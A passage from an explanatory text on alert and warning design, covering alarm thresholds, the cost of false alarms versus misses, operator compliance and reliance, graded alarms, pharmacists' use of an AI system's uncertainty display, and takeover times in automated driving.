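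Suppose a miss does as much harm as 100 unnecessary interventions, such as shutting down a pump that is working properly. An operator checks every alert using information independent of the machine's, and confirms 95% of the real problems but also mistakenly confirms 5% of the false alarms. The table gives the total harm, measured in unnecessary interventions, and leaves out the effort of checking.

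| Machine's threshold | Machine acts alone | Operator checks every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (H = 95%, F = 5%) | 550 | 122 |
| Middle (H = 83%, F = 0.95%) | 267 | 218 |

The middle threshold is best if the machine acts alone, but the lenient one is much better when the operator checks every alert, because the operator can reject most of the extra false alarms but cannot confirm a problem that never triggered an alert. However, the lenient threshold gives the operator 509 alerts to check instead of 103. It remains the better choice only if checking an alert is less than about a quarter as bad as an unnecessary intervention, and if the operator checks later alerts as carefully as the first ones.

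Most of this benefit disappears if the operator uses the same information as the machine. With independent information and the lenient threshold, the two together catch 9.0 problems and make 25 unnecessary interventions. If the operator instead sees only the machine's evidence, including its errors, and uses the same threshold, every alert looks like a real problem and the check removes none of the 500 false alarms. A stricter operator can cut these to 25, but the pair then catches only 6.9 problems. The machine could have achieved the same result alone with a stricter threshold.

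Checking an alert against a second sensor, a camera or a call to someone on the site is therefore more useful than studying the same reading again. Two checks may still not be enough if the problem is rare. Swets and colleagues cite a calculation for a company that screens its employees for HIV when about 0.3% are infected. In that calculation, an employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of being infected.

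The number of false alarms also affects how accurate the operator's final decisions look. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm* (2023) had people classify simulated alarms from a network security system as true or false. The study defines "false alarm rate" as the share of alarms that are false (1 minus the predictive value), not as F. This rate was 50% for one group and 86% for the other. The 86% group's median precision (the share of alarms they accepted that were real) was 47% lower, and they were 40% slower. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they identified.

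Lower precision does not show that the second group judged alarms less well, because precision falls when a larger share of alarms are false, even if judgment stays the same. An analyst who accepts 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. The slower work is better evidence that the extra false alarms affected people.

An operator who also watches the original readings can catch problems that the machine misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* discusses this parallel arrangement for systems that warn of conflicts between aircraft. If the machine misses 42% of problems, as it does at the strict threshold, and the operator independently misses half, together they miss 21%. But the operator's false alarms add to the machine's, and the operator has to keep watching the readings as well as answer alerts.

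In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) had 65 engineering students monitor engine gauges while doing two other tasks. An alarm signaled between 69% and 94% of malfunctions, depending on the group. Students with the least reliable alarm caught 75% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the most reliable one caught 51%, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the students dealt with every malfunction that the alarm signaled, these figures imply that student and alarm together caught 92% of malfunctions with the least reliable alarm and 97% with the most reliable one. The most reliable alarm therefore still gave the better overall result, but by about 5 percentage points, compared with a difference of 25 points between the alarms alone.

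### Putting a price on a miss

The best threshold depends on how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one miss, and they are often unwilling to name a number. Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid discharging one violent patient. The harm from false alarms can also be hard to estimate. One aircraft circling a busy airport in response to a wind-shear alarm can put extra strain on air traffic control for several hours.

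The harm from a mistaken alert also depends on what people do with it. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (Scurich, 2022) discusses algorithms that help decide whether an airline passenger should get extra screening or go on a no-fly list. A mistaken search takes some of the passenger's time, while being wrongly put on the list can stop them from flying at all. The threshold for the list should therefore be much stricter, even if both decisions use the same score.

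Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody states it. In the example, the strict threshold is best only if a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. A manager who thinks missing a failed pump is worse than that can conclude that the threshold is too strict. Swets and colleagues argue that stating this judgment openly invites criticism, but that the criticism can lead to better decisions. They report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, which amounts to treating false alarms as harmless.

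Without an agreed threshold, people may use very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force had 254 technicians inspect metal specimens for cracks, using ultrasound or electrical currents. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. In a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centers, some would advise a patient against pregnancy once the probability of infection passed 15%, while others would wait until it reached 95%. If correct advice does no harm, the first group is treating failure to warn an infected patient as nearly six times as bad as a mistaken warning, while the second is treating a mistaken warning as 19 times as bad as failure to warn.

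A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often good enough. Suppose a miss is actually as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but the designer sets the threshold as if it were as bad as 500. The total harm in the example rises by only about 8%, because the reduction in false alarms offsets most of the harm from the extra misses. If the designer assumes 100, total harm rises by about 82%.

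The formula also treats all false alarms as equally harmful, however many there are. That is unrealistic if frequent false alarms make operators less likely to answer the next real alert. The harm assigned to a false alarm should include this effect, which designers can estimate only by measuring how operators respond.

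## How operators respond to false alarms and missed events

An operator with an alert system has to decide what to do when it sounds and how closely to watch when it is silent. In 2001 Joachim Meyer named these behaviors compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. For example, a technician monitoring a pump complies fully by walking to it at every alert and relies fully by never looking at its gauges between alerts.

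Meyer's distinction implies that frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, because operators discover false alarms by answering alerts. Misses occur while the system is silent, so frequent misses should reduce reliance and make operators check the gauges more. A more lenient threshold replaces some misses with false alarms, so it should make operators slower to answer alerts but freer to do other work between them.

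Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured both behaviors as shifts in the response criterion (c). Eighty students judged from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. They did this first alone and then with an aid that showed a red cue for a faulty product and a green cue for a good one. The two measures are:

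compliance = c alone − c after a red cue

reliance = c after a green cue − c alone

If a student's criterion is 0.1 when working alone, −0.4 after a red cue and 0.8 after a green cue, the student's compliance is 0.5 and reliance is 0.7.

The more accurate the aid is, the further students should shift their criterion in response to its cues. Half of the products were faulty, so a red cue that is right 90% of the time changes the odds of a fault from even to 9 to 1. The researchers designed the task so that students working alone would have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.68. At that sensitivity, and with equal penalties for both kinds of error, the best response to such a cue is to lower the criterion by ln 9 / 1.68, or about 1.3. If the cue is right only 70% of the time, the best shift is about 0.5.

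The students underused the aid that was right 90% of the time. Feedback after each decision increased their use of it and improved their results. They also used the aid that was right 70% of the time, which Wiczorek and Meyer consider misuse because the students' own sensitivity was higher. That seems too harsh, because a shift of about 0.5 would have helped the students if the aid's errors were independent of theirs.

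### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists call the loss of compliance after many false alarms the cry-wolf effect, a name Shlomo Breznitz used as the title of a 1983 book. Operators may respond to alerts later or stop responding to some of them. Onnasch and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Getty and colleagues (1995) as evidence that people react more slowly to alarms once they know from experience that many are false.

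People who ignore some alarms often seem to respond at about the rate at which alarms prove true, a habit known as probability matching. This is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. Matching does more damage when most alarms are false. If 25% are true, a matching operator ignores three quarters of the real problems that the alarms signal. Responding to every alarm would then be better if missing a real problem is more than three times as bad as responding to a false alarm.

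Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in the alarms' predictive value, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. If people had matched this share exactly to the predictive value, it would have risen by 10 points.

Group averages can give a false impression of matching, though. If seven of ten operators answer every alarm and three answer none, the group answers 70% of alarms, but no individual is matching. Schuler describes experiments in which Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had people run a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose predictive value ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check an alarm, most either answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Participants ignored nearly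 all alarms only when the predictive value was 50% or lower.

In an earlier study by Bliss and colleagues, just under 10% of participants went to that extreme, so the habit varies with the task and with how researchers define it. Designers need different remedies for the two patterns because operators who each skip a few alarms will probably catch a problem that sets off several in a row, but an operator who has stopped answering altogether will not.

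### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Early experiments supported the prediction that each kind of error affects a different behavior. In a 2006 study by Dixon and Wickens, which Schuler recounts, people flew simulated missions while using an automated aid to monitor gauges for ten system failures. One version of the aid added five false alarms, and another missed five of the failures. People monitored the gauges worse when the aid gave false alarms, and they did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures.

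Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested the prediction more strictly. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. According to Schuler, misses reduced reliance, as predicted, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid also did worse on a tracking task (keeping a moving cursor on a target) than people with the miss-prone aid or no aid.

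False alarms may have this wider effect because they are easier to notice than misses. When an alarm sounds and nothing is wrong, the error is obvious, but an operator who overlooks a failure may never learn that the alarm missed it too. Someone who has seen a system make many obvious errors might reasonably also trust it less when it is silent.

The result came from an aid that was only 60% reliable, which is unusually poor, so it does not show that false alarms are always worse. Wickens and Dixon pooled about 20 studies in 2007 and found that people did worse with an aid than without one once its reliability fell below about 70%.

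Eye tracking supports the other half of the prediction, that misses mainly affect reliance. In the engine-gauge experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, the alarms missed some malfunctions but never gave false alarms. While the alarm was silent, students with the least reliable one spent a growing share of their time looking at the gauges, much like students who had no alarm. Once an alarm sounded, students needed less time on the gauges as the session went on, whatever the alarm's reliability.

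The extra watching made tracking worse over time. The students with the least reliable alarm were the best at the tracking task at first, but their average error rose by about 8% over half an hour while the other groups improved. By the last ten minutes, all the groups tracked about equally well.

Relying heavily on a good system is sensible, but it makes operators likely to overlook the few events the system misses. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, described by Onnasch and colleagues, people monitored aircraft displays with support systems that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable the system, the fewer of its misses people noticed, and experience over three sessions of about 100 minutes did not help.

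### Two thresholds in a cockpit

These experiments mostly changed one kind of error at a time, but moving an alert's threshold changes both. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). The pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while a display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft, adding a new one every ten seconds. They had to click on any aircraft that would come within three nautical miles. An imperfect alert, either a red border or a voice, warned of these conflicts.

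Twelve pilots used an alert with a neutral threshold, which produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. In a second experiment, twelve other pilots used an alert with a more lenient threshold, which produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The alert's sensitivity (d′) was similar in both experiments, at 1.33 and 1.54.

Pilots with the lenient threshold did much better. Their sensitivity to conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other group, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. Response times did not differ significantly overall, but the lenient group was about a second slower in some conditions, such as when tracking was easy, which could be a mild cry-wolf effect.

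Wickens and Colcombe also measured compliance and reliance directly. Fast responses to correct alerts indicated high compliance, and slow responses to conflicts that the alert missed indicated high reliance. With the ordinary alert, both were higher at the lenient threshold, although compliance was predicted to fall. Their abstract still reports lower compliance, which fits the slower responses in some conditions better than it fits this direct comparison.

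Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that the large gain in sensitivity is hard to explain. The alert improved too little to account for it. Each threshold had its own experiment with only 12 pilots, so the second group may have been better at the task. About 70% of the alerts were true even at the lenient threshold, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when nearly all alerts are false.

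Colcombe's dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (2006), reports four experiments with this kind of display. It reached the opposite conclusion about performance on other tasks, finding that more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate memory. Both results are possible in principle. A lenient alert threshold lets pilots stop watching the traffic between alerts but also interrupts them more often, and small changes in a task could determine which effect is larger.

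Compliance and reliance are useful as separate measures, but the two kinds of trust behind them are only partly separable. Misses mostly affect reliance, while false alarms can affect both compliance and reliance, at least when they are frequent and obvious.

It is also unclear whether errors affect people's response to alarms more than their reliance on silence. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people acted on about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell just as much when the accuracy of silence dropped only from 98% to 93%. Misses therefore had a larger effect per percentage point, but the two changes in accuracy are nearly the same size when measured as odds. The odds of being right fell by a factor of nearly four in both cases, from 9:1 to about 2.3:1 for alarms and from 49:1 to about 13:1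 for silence.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The best-known evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from a field study, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), which analyzed aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts at US control centers. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

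Controllers can judge an alert for themselves because their radar display shows the aircraft concerned. The chemical plant experiments suggest that being able to check matters a great deal, but only when operators have time to do it. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against the underlying data, participants ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. When the other task became more demanding, they began to ignore alarms again.

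People also check alarms selectively. In Schuler's pooled data, they were more likely to check an alarm than to act on it without checking when fewer than about 70% of alarms were true. The exact figure is uncertain because only three studies recorded checks.

Expertise probably helps in other ways. A controller who has followed two aircraft for ten minutes has already judged whether they will conflict and can compare the alert with that judgment, unlike someone who first sees the situation when the alert sounds. The controllers' alerts were also true more than half the time on average, and in the chemical plant only people whose alarms were true half the time or less gave up on them. The field study is good evidence that experts can tolerate a moderate number of false alarms, but it does not show how they would respond if 98% were false.

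### Correct alerts that need no action

The controllers' early course changes also show why operators who don't respond to an alert aren't always neglecting it. If a controller has already told a pilot to turn, an alert that two aircraft are converging may be correct but require no further action. This differs from a false alarm, which reports a problem that does not exist.

Suppose a system issues 100 alerts. Forty flag a problem the operator needs to deal with, 30 flag a real problem that someone is already handling, and 30 are false alarms. The predictive value is 70%, but only 40% call for action. An operator who responds to exactly those 40 has made no mistakes, although a record of responses would show that the operator ignored 60% of the alerts.

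A better sensor could remove the 30 false alarms but not the 30 unnecessary alerts. The system could avoid those only if it received data on what the operator had already done, such as the new course when the controller enters it.

False alarms and unnecessary alarms may affect operators differently. In a driving simulator, Lees and Lee (2007) found that random false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a collision warning and their compliance with it, while unnecessary alarms with an understandable cause in the traffic increased both. For example, if a car ahead brakes and then turns off the road, the driver can see why the warning sounded and has some evidence that it works. This benefit would presumably fade if unnecessary alarms came all day, since each one still takes time to dismiss.

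### Telling operators about false alarms

Operators usually have to learn from experience how often alerts are false. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling them helps. Seventy people from a university community, none of them trained sonar operators, looked for mines in images of the seafloor. An automated system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Half the images contained a mine.

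Everyone used the system at two settings. At one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. It was right on 83% of images at both settings. Only one of the two groups was told before each block which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate.

People in the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the system had more false alarms. Their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01, while the informed group's barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. The uninformed group's shift is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, which would lead people to discount the boxes. The likely reason is that participants received no feedback on their decisions in these blocks. They could not easily tell that more of the boxes were false, and people who go along with the system will respond "mine" more often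 when it draws more boxes.

The informed group trusted the system more overall. Trust did not differ significantly between the two settings, although the paper's conclusion suggests at one point that false alarms reduced it. Telling people about the false alarms did not significantly improve their ability to find mines. Participants were right on 81% and 82% of images with the system's help, and on 84% in their second block without it.

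The instructions may have made false alarms seem more common than they were. They stated that false alarms would occur on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those were the rates for images without a mine, and the rates across all images were half as high. This wording could explain some of the informed group's caution.

Other evidence suggests that experience matters more than what people hear beforehand. Schuler describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people used a 75% reliable aid for two or four days after reading statements that made it sound better or worse than it was. The statements did not affect compliance or reliance. In Schuler's own experiments, people who knew how likely an alarm was to be true adjusted their behavior slightly faster than people who did not. Accurate figures may therefore be most useful at the start, or just after a threshold changes, before operators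 have seen enough alerts to judge for themselves.

### Alerts that state how likely a problem is

A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, gives information about the current alert, whereas a general figure describes all alerts together. An ordinary two-stage system has one threshold. A four-stage system has three thresholds, which divide its output into silence and three grades of alert.

The table uses the strict, middle and lenient thresholds together to extend the earlier example of 10,000 events, in which the machine marked some alerts as urgent.

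| System and signal | Events | Real problems | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage: alert | 509 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| Two-stage: silence | 9,491 | 0.5 | 0.005% |
| Four-stage: high | 16 | 5.8 | 37% |
| Four-stage: medium | 87 | 2.5 | 2.9% |
| Four-stage: low | 406 | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| Four-stage: silence | 9,491 | 0.5 | 0.005% |

Both systems detect the same problems, but the four-stage system gives the operator more of the machine's information. The operator can stop other work immediately for the 16 high alerts, check the 87 medium ones soon, and look at the rest when there is time.

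Experiments on graded alarms have produced mixed results. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues compared two-stage and four-stage alarms with six students, who each did roughly 8,000 trials of a monitoring task while tracking a target. The four-stage alarms helped only when the tracking was difficult. In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and ordinary alarms while people also did another task. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, complied more with alarms and did better on both tasks. Participants handled both kinds of alarm better when they could check them against raw data, but checking hurt their other task only with ordinary alarms. This is the expected benefit of grading, which shows people which alarms are worth the time to check.

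Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit. In some sessions, their student pilots used a three-stage alert, with an amber border or the words "traffic traffic" for close calls and a red border or "conflict conflict" for clearer ones. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with the three-stage alert than with the two-stage alert. In both experiments, the three-stage alert also slowed pilots in some conditions when tracking was difficult.

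Their event counts suggest a reason. At the neutral threshold, a red graded alert was true 81% of the time, hardly better than the 78% for an ordinary alert. An amber alert was true 48% of the time, compared with a 57% rate of real conflicts among all aircraft in those sessions, so it gave pilots little guidance on whether to act beyond showing that the case was close. At the lenient threshold, a red alert was no more trustworthy than an ordinary one (71% against 72%). In the table above, by contrast, a high alert is about 20 times as likely to be real as an ungraded one.

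Grading alerts should help most when the grades differ enough to justify different actions and the operator has other work that alerts could interrupt. It also helps if the operator can check uncertain cases with little effort. If every alert requires the same response, grades only give the operator more to interpret.

Operators are likely to ignore lower-grade alerts that are rarely true and hard to check. In the chemical plant, some people stopped answering alarms that were true half the time, so few would probably keep answering alarms that are true 0.3% of the time. An operator who ignored the low-grade alerts in the table would have 406 fewer alerts to answer but would miss 1.2 of the 9.5 problems. This has the same effect as moving the threshold to the middle setting, which is a mistake if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

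### Showing pharmacists an AI system's uncertainty

AI systems that classify images can attach a confidence to each answer, in effect an alert with many stages. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists, who compared a photograph of each filled medicine bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI help. In each set, 24 bottles contained the wrong drug.

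The system recommended rejecting 22 of the 24 misfilled bottles and 16 of the 76 correct ones. Half of the pharmacists saw only checkboxes showing whether features such as color and shape matched. The other half also saw a chart of 50 probabilities the system had calculated for its answer. A wider spread meant the system was less certain.

When the AI system approved a misfilled bottle, pharmacists with the chart rejected it 83% of the time, compared with 77% for those without. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so these percentages correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. That difference is far too small to show that the chart protected pharmacists against bad advice, which is the effect Lester and colleagues emphasize.

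The table gives the complete results, combining the published percentages for good and bad advice. The problem to detect is a misfilled bottle.

| Help | Misfilled bottles rejected (hits) | Correct bottles rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 5.4% | 2.49 | 0.36 |
| AI advice | 91% | 4.6% | 3.00 | 0.19 |
| AI advice with uncertainty | 95% | 7.6% | 3.08 | −0.11 |

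The AI advice clearly helped the pharmacists tell misfilled bottles from correct ones. Adding the uncertainty chart hardly changed how well they could do this, but pharmacists who saw it were more willing to reject a bottle. Because most bottles were correct, this willingness led to slightly fewer correct decisions overall (93.1% against 94.2%).

The chart could still be worthwhile for a pharmacy if a misfilled bottle could seriously harm a patient. If 100 of 10,000 bottles were misfilled and these rates held, pharmacists would catch about 95 of them with the chart and about 91 without it. With the chart, they would also reject nearly 300 more correct bottles, or about 65 for each extra error caught. A pharmacy might get the same result without a chart by asking pharmacists to be stricter.

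Pharmacists with the chart were also faster than those without it, except when the AI system wrongly recommended rejecting a correct bottle. But the pharmacists with the chart were about seven years younger on average, so the chart may not fully explain the difference in speed.

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), the same pharmacists rated their trust in the AI system after each bottle. By the end, trust was higher in the group with the chart. It fell more sharply in that group when the system approved a wrong drug, probably because the chart had shown high certainty. Trust fell even after the system correctly rejected a misfilled bottle. In 16 of those 22 cases, the chart had shown a wide spread. One pharmacist said that red in the chart "made me double check", which fits the stricter decisions in the table.

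With graded alerts in general, users may take an uncertain warning as a sign that the system is unreliable, even when the stated uncertainty is accurate. Training could help, especially if it includes examples in which an uncertain warning turned out to be right.

A simpler way to reduce the number of signals is to show the AI system's opinion only when it differs from the person's. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*. When the system wrongly challenged a decision to accept a correct bottle, trust fell by about two points more on a 100-point scale than when wrong advice had been visible from the start. The difference is small, and trust ratings do not show whether pharmacists would ignore the next challenge. But when a system appears only to disagree, people give it little credit for the times it agreed,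 and false alarms make up a larger share of the advice they see.

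## How early an alert must come and what an interruption costs

An operator can trust an alert, answer it at once and still be too late. The lead time of an alert is the time between the alert and the last moment at which intervention still works. An alert is early enough only if:

lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

These steps happen in sequence, so an alert that is hard to notice leaves less time for the later ones. In *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks* (Cun, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people worked through the steps of a simulated aircraft take-off and had to press a key within eight seconds of any alarm. When a visual-only alarm began to flash about three seconds after an easy routine step, 16 of the 22 missed it. Nobody missed an alarm at that point if it included sound or vibration.

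At the three other moments the researchers tested, at most two people missed the visual alarm. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people relaxed after finishing the easy step. The result shows how much the time an operator takes to notice an alarm can depend on what they have just been doing.

### Early and late collision warnings

In *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) measured how much difference about a second of extra warning makes. In a realistic simulator, 120 drivers followed another car at 35 or 55 miles an hour (56 or 89 km/h). Occasionally, a recorded voice asked them to press a button near the rear-view mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapid series of numbers. Twice, the button press also made the car ahead brake hard. Other traffic made it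 difficult to steer around the car, so drivers had to brake.

A third of the drivers had no warning system. The others heard a tone and saw an icon, either early or late. The late warning was timed for drivers who would brake at 0.75 g (three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity), while the early one was timed for braking at only 0.40 g, which left more room. On average, the early warning came about 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, and the late one after 1.34 seconds.

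| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking events that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Time until the driver released the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Time from first touching the brake to braking hardest | 1.91 s | 1.74 s | 1.42 s |

The warnings helped by getting drivers to release the accelerator sooner. They did not make drivers move to the brake faster or brake harder. The early warning gave drivers enough time to brake more gradually, which may also lower the risk of being hit from behind.

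This worked example uses the experiment's freeway condition. Two cars travel at 55 miles an hour, 42 meters apart, and the front one brakes at 0.40 g. It stops after 77 meters, so the driver behind has 119 meters to stop. Drivers facing this rate of braking slowed at about 0.55 g on average. Stopping from 55 miles an hour at that rate takes 56 meters, which leaves the driver 63 meters, or 2.56 seconds at full speed, before having to brake.

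| | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warning comes after | 0.12 s | 1.58 s |
| Lead time | 2.44 s | 0.98 s |
| From warning to releasing the accelerator | 1.14 s | 0.76 s |
| From accelerator to brake | 0.48 s | 0.48 s |
| Time to spare | 0.82 s | −0.26 s |

The time from the warning to releasing the accelerator covers noticing, understanding and deciding. With the late warning, the driver in the example starts to brake about a quarter of a second too late and hits the car ahead while going roughly 24 km/h faster than it. The example is approximate because the release times are averages across all conditions in the experiment. Most drivers with the late warning avoided a collision, partly because some noticed the danger before the warning sounded.

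The late warning halved collisions even though it barely changed the average time to release the accelerator, apparently because it made very slow responses less common. Lee and colleagues sorted 236 of the events into six patterns of response. In the slowest pattern, drivers released the accelerator after 3.0 seconds on average, and 85% of these events ended in a collision. This pattern made up 14% of the events but nearly half of the collisions. It occurred 24 times without a warning, 7 times with the late warning and 3 times with the early one.

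Drivers in this group moved from the accelerator to the brake in 0.31 seconds, faster than any other group, and reached their hardest braking soonest. These quick movements could not make up for starting to respond late. The groups were defined partly by how close each event came to a collision, which exaggerates the differences between them, but the warnings clearly made very late responses rarer.

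The warnings probably worked better in the experiment than they would on the road. Drivers received only about three in half an hour, and every one was correct. They also learned quickly, and the collision rate fell from 38.3% in the first braking event to 12.5% in the second. A driver on the road may go years between such events, and so is more like someone facing the first one. But a follow-up with 20 undistracted drivers found that the early warning helped them too. Making the tone louder had no consistent effect.

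### Asking a driver to take over

A collision warning goes to someone who is already driving. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the person can do something else until the system reaches a limit and signals them to take over. They then have to stop what they are doing and work out what is happening on the road before they can respond.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeover requests. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. It cites *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which analyzed 520 cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages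 for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The effect of a secondary task depends on whether it occupies the driver's eyes or hands. Zhang and colleagues found longer takeover times when people did a visual task or held a device. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), takeover times are about the same with a listening task as with no task. *When Context Dominates* (2026) reports that people who are reading look at the road less often than people doing a listening task, and their takeovers are slower and less stable.

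In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, a phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2 seconds to response time, while dense traffic added roughly a second. In another, younger people who were reading took 3.6 seconds on average to respond, and older people took 4.3 seconds. The second experiment involved no urgent danger, and urgency usually makes people respond faster, so the difference between the two experiments does not measure the effect of reading.

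The effect of traffic on takeover time is uncertain. Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 51 studies and found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic. They suggest that drivers pay more attention when the road is busy. But heavy traffic could also give drivers more to check before acting, and which effect is larger may depend on the situation.

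### Designing for slow responders

Takeover times are skewed to the right. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, and an alert timed for the average will not give them enough time. The older readers' measured times had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times followed a lognormal curve, a common skewed shape, 29% of these readers would not yet have begun to steer or brake after five seconds, 8% after seven seconds and about 1% after ten seconds.

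Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread rise together, so anything that slows the average driver is likely to delay the slowest drivers even more. If a task doubled both the mean and the standard deviation in the example, 29% of people would still not have begun after ten seconds.

Researchers call the time a car allows for a takeover its time budget. It usually runs until the car would reach the obstacle, so it is longer than the lead time, which ends when the driver can no longer avoid it. Experiments often use a budget of 7 seconds, and the studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. They subtract average takeover times from the recommended budgets to get a typical buffer of 6 seconds.

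That figure may partly reflect which time budgets the experimenters chose to test. Eight of the 11 studies behind the recommended budgets recommended the longest one they had tested, or a longer one. A study that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but it can't show that seven is enough.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more warning, which uses up some of the extra time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites earlier analyses in which each additional second of warning lengthened takeover by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. At that rate, increasing the warning from five seconds to ten would add 1 to 1.5 seconds to the takeover and leave the driver with 3.5 to 4 more seconds after it. Sekadakis and Yannis found a smaller increase of 1.8% per additional second of warning, or about 0.05 seconds for an average takeover.

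### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

A driver can take the controls quickly without understanding the situation. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste probably explains part of this, since a driver may swerve before checking the next lane. But an emergency can cause both a quick response and a crash, so the correlation does not show that waiting would have made these drivers safer.

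Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, recorded what happened after takeovers on real roads. Their 364 drivers used assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and most took over without being asked. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after switch-off than it had in the five seconds before.

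When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Half the conflicts took longer than about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted more than five seconds. Wang and Zhou chose cases in which the gap was still closing, so some further decline in time to collision was likely. In a broader set of 3,827 takeovers, the figure was lower, at 62.5%.

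The reason is that light braking does not immediately increase the time to collision. It begins to rise only when:

difference in deceleration > (closing speed)² / gap

If a car is 40 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second, the time to collision is four seconds. That time starts to rise only if the driver slows by more than 2.5 meters per second squared (10²/40) relative to the car ahead. If the driver brakes more gently than that, the danger is still growing even though the driver has taken over.

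An alert may give the driver enough time to touch the brake but not enough for braking to prevent a collision. Tests of takeover requests therefore need to measure how close the car came to a collision as well as how quickly the driver responded.

### Why earlier alerts are more often false

Late alerts cause collisions, but issuing every alert much earlier would mean relying on weaker evidence, as with the cumulative-sum detector. Here the evidence is weaker because the system has to predict events further ahead.

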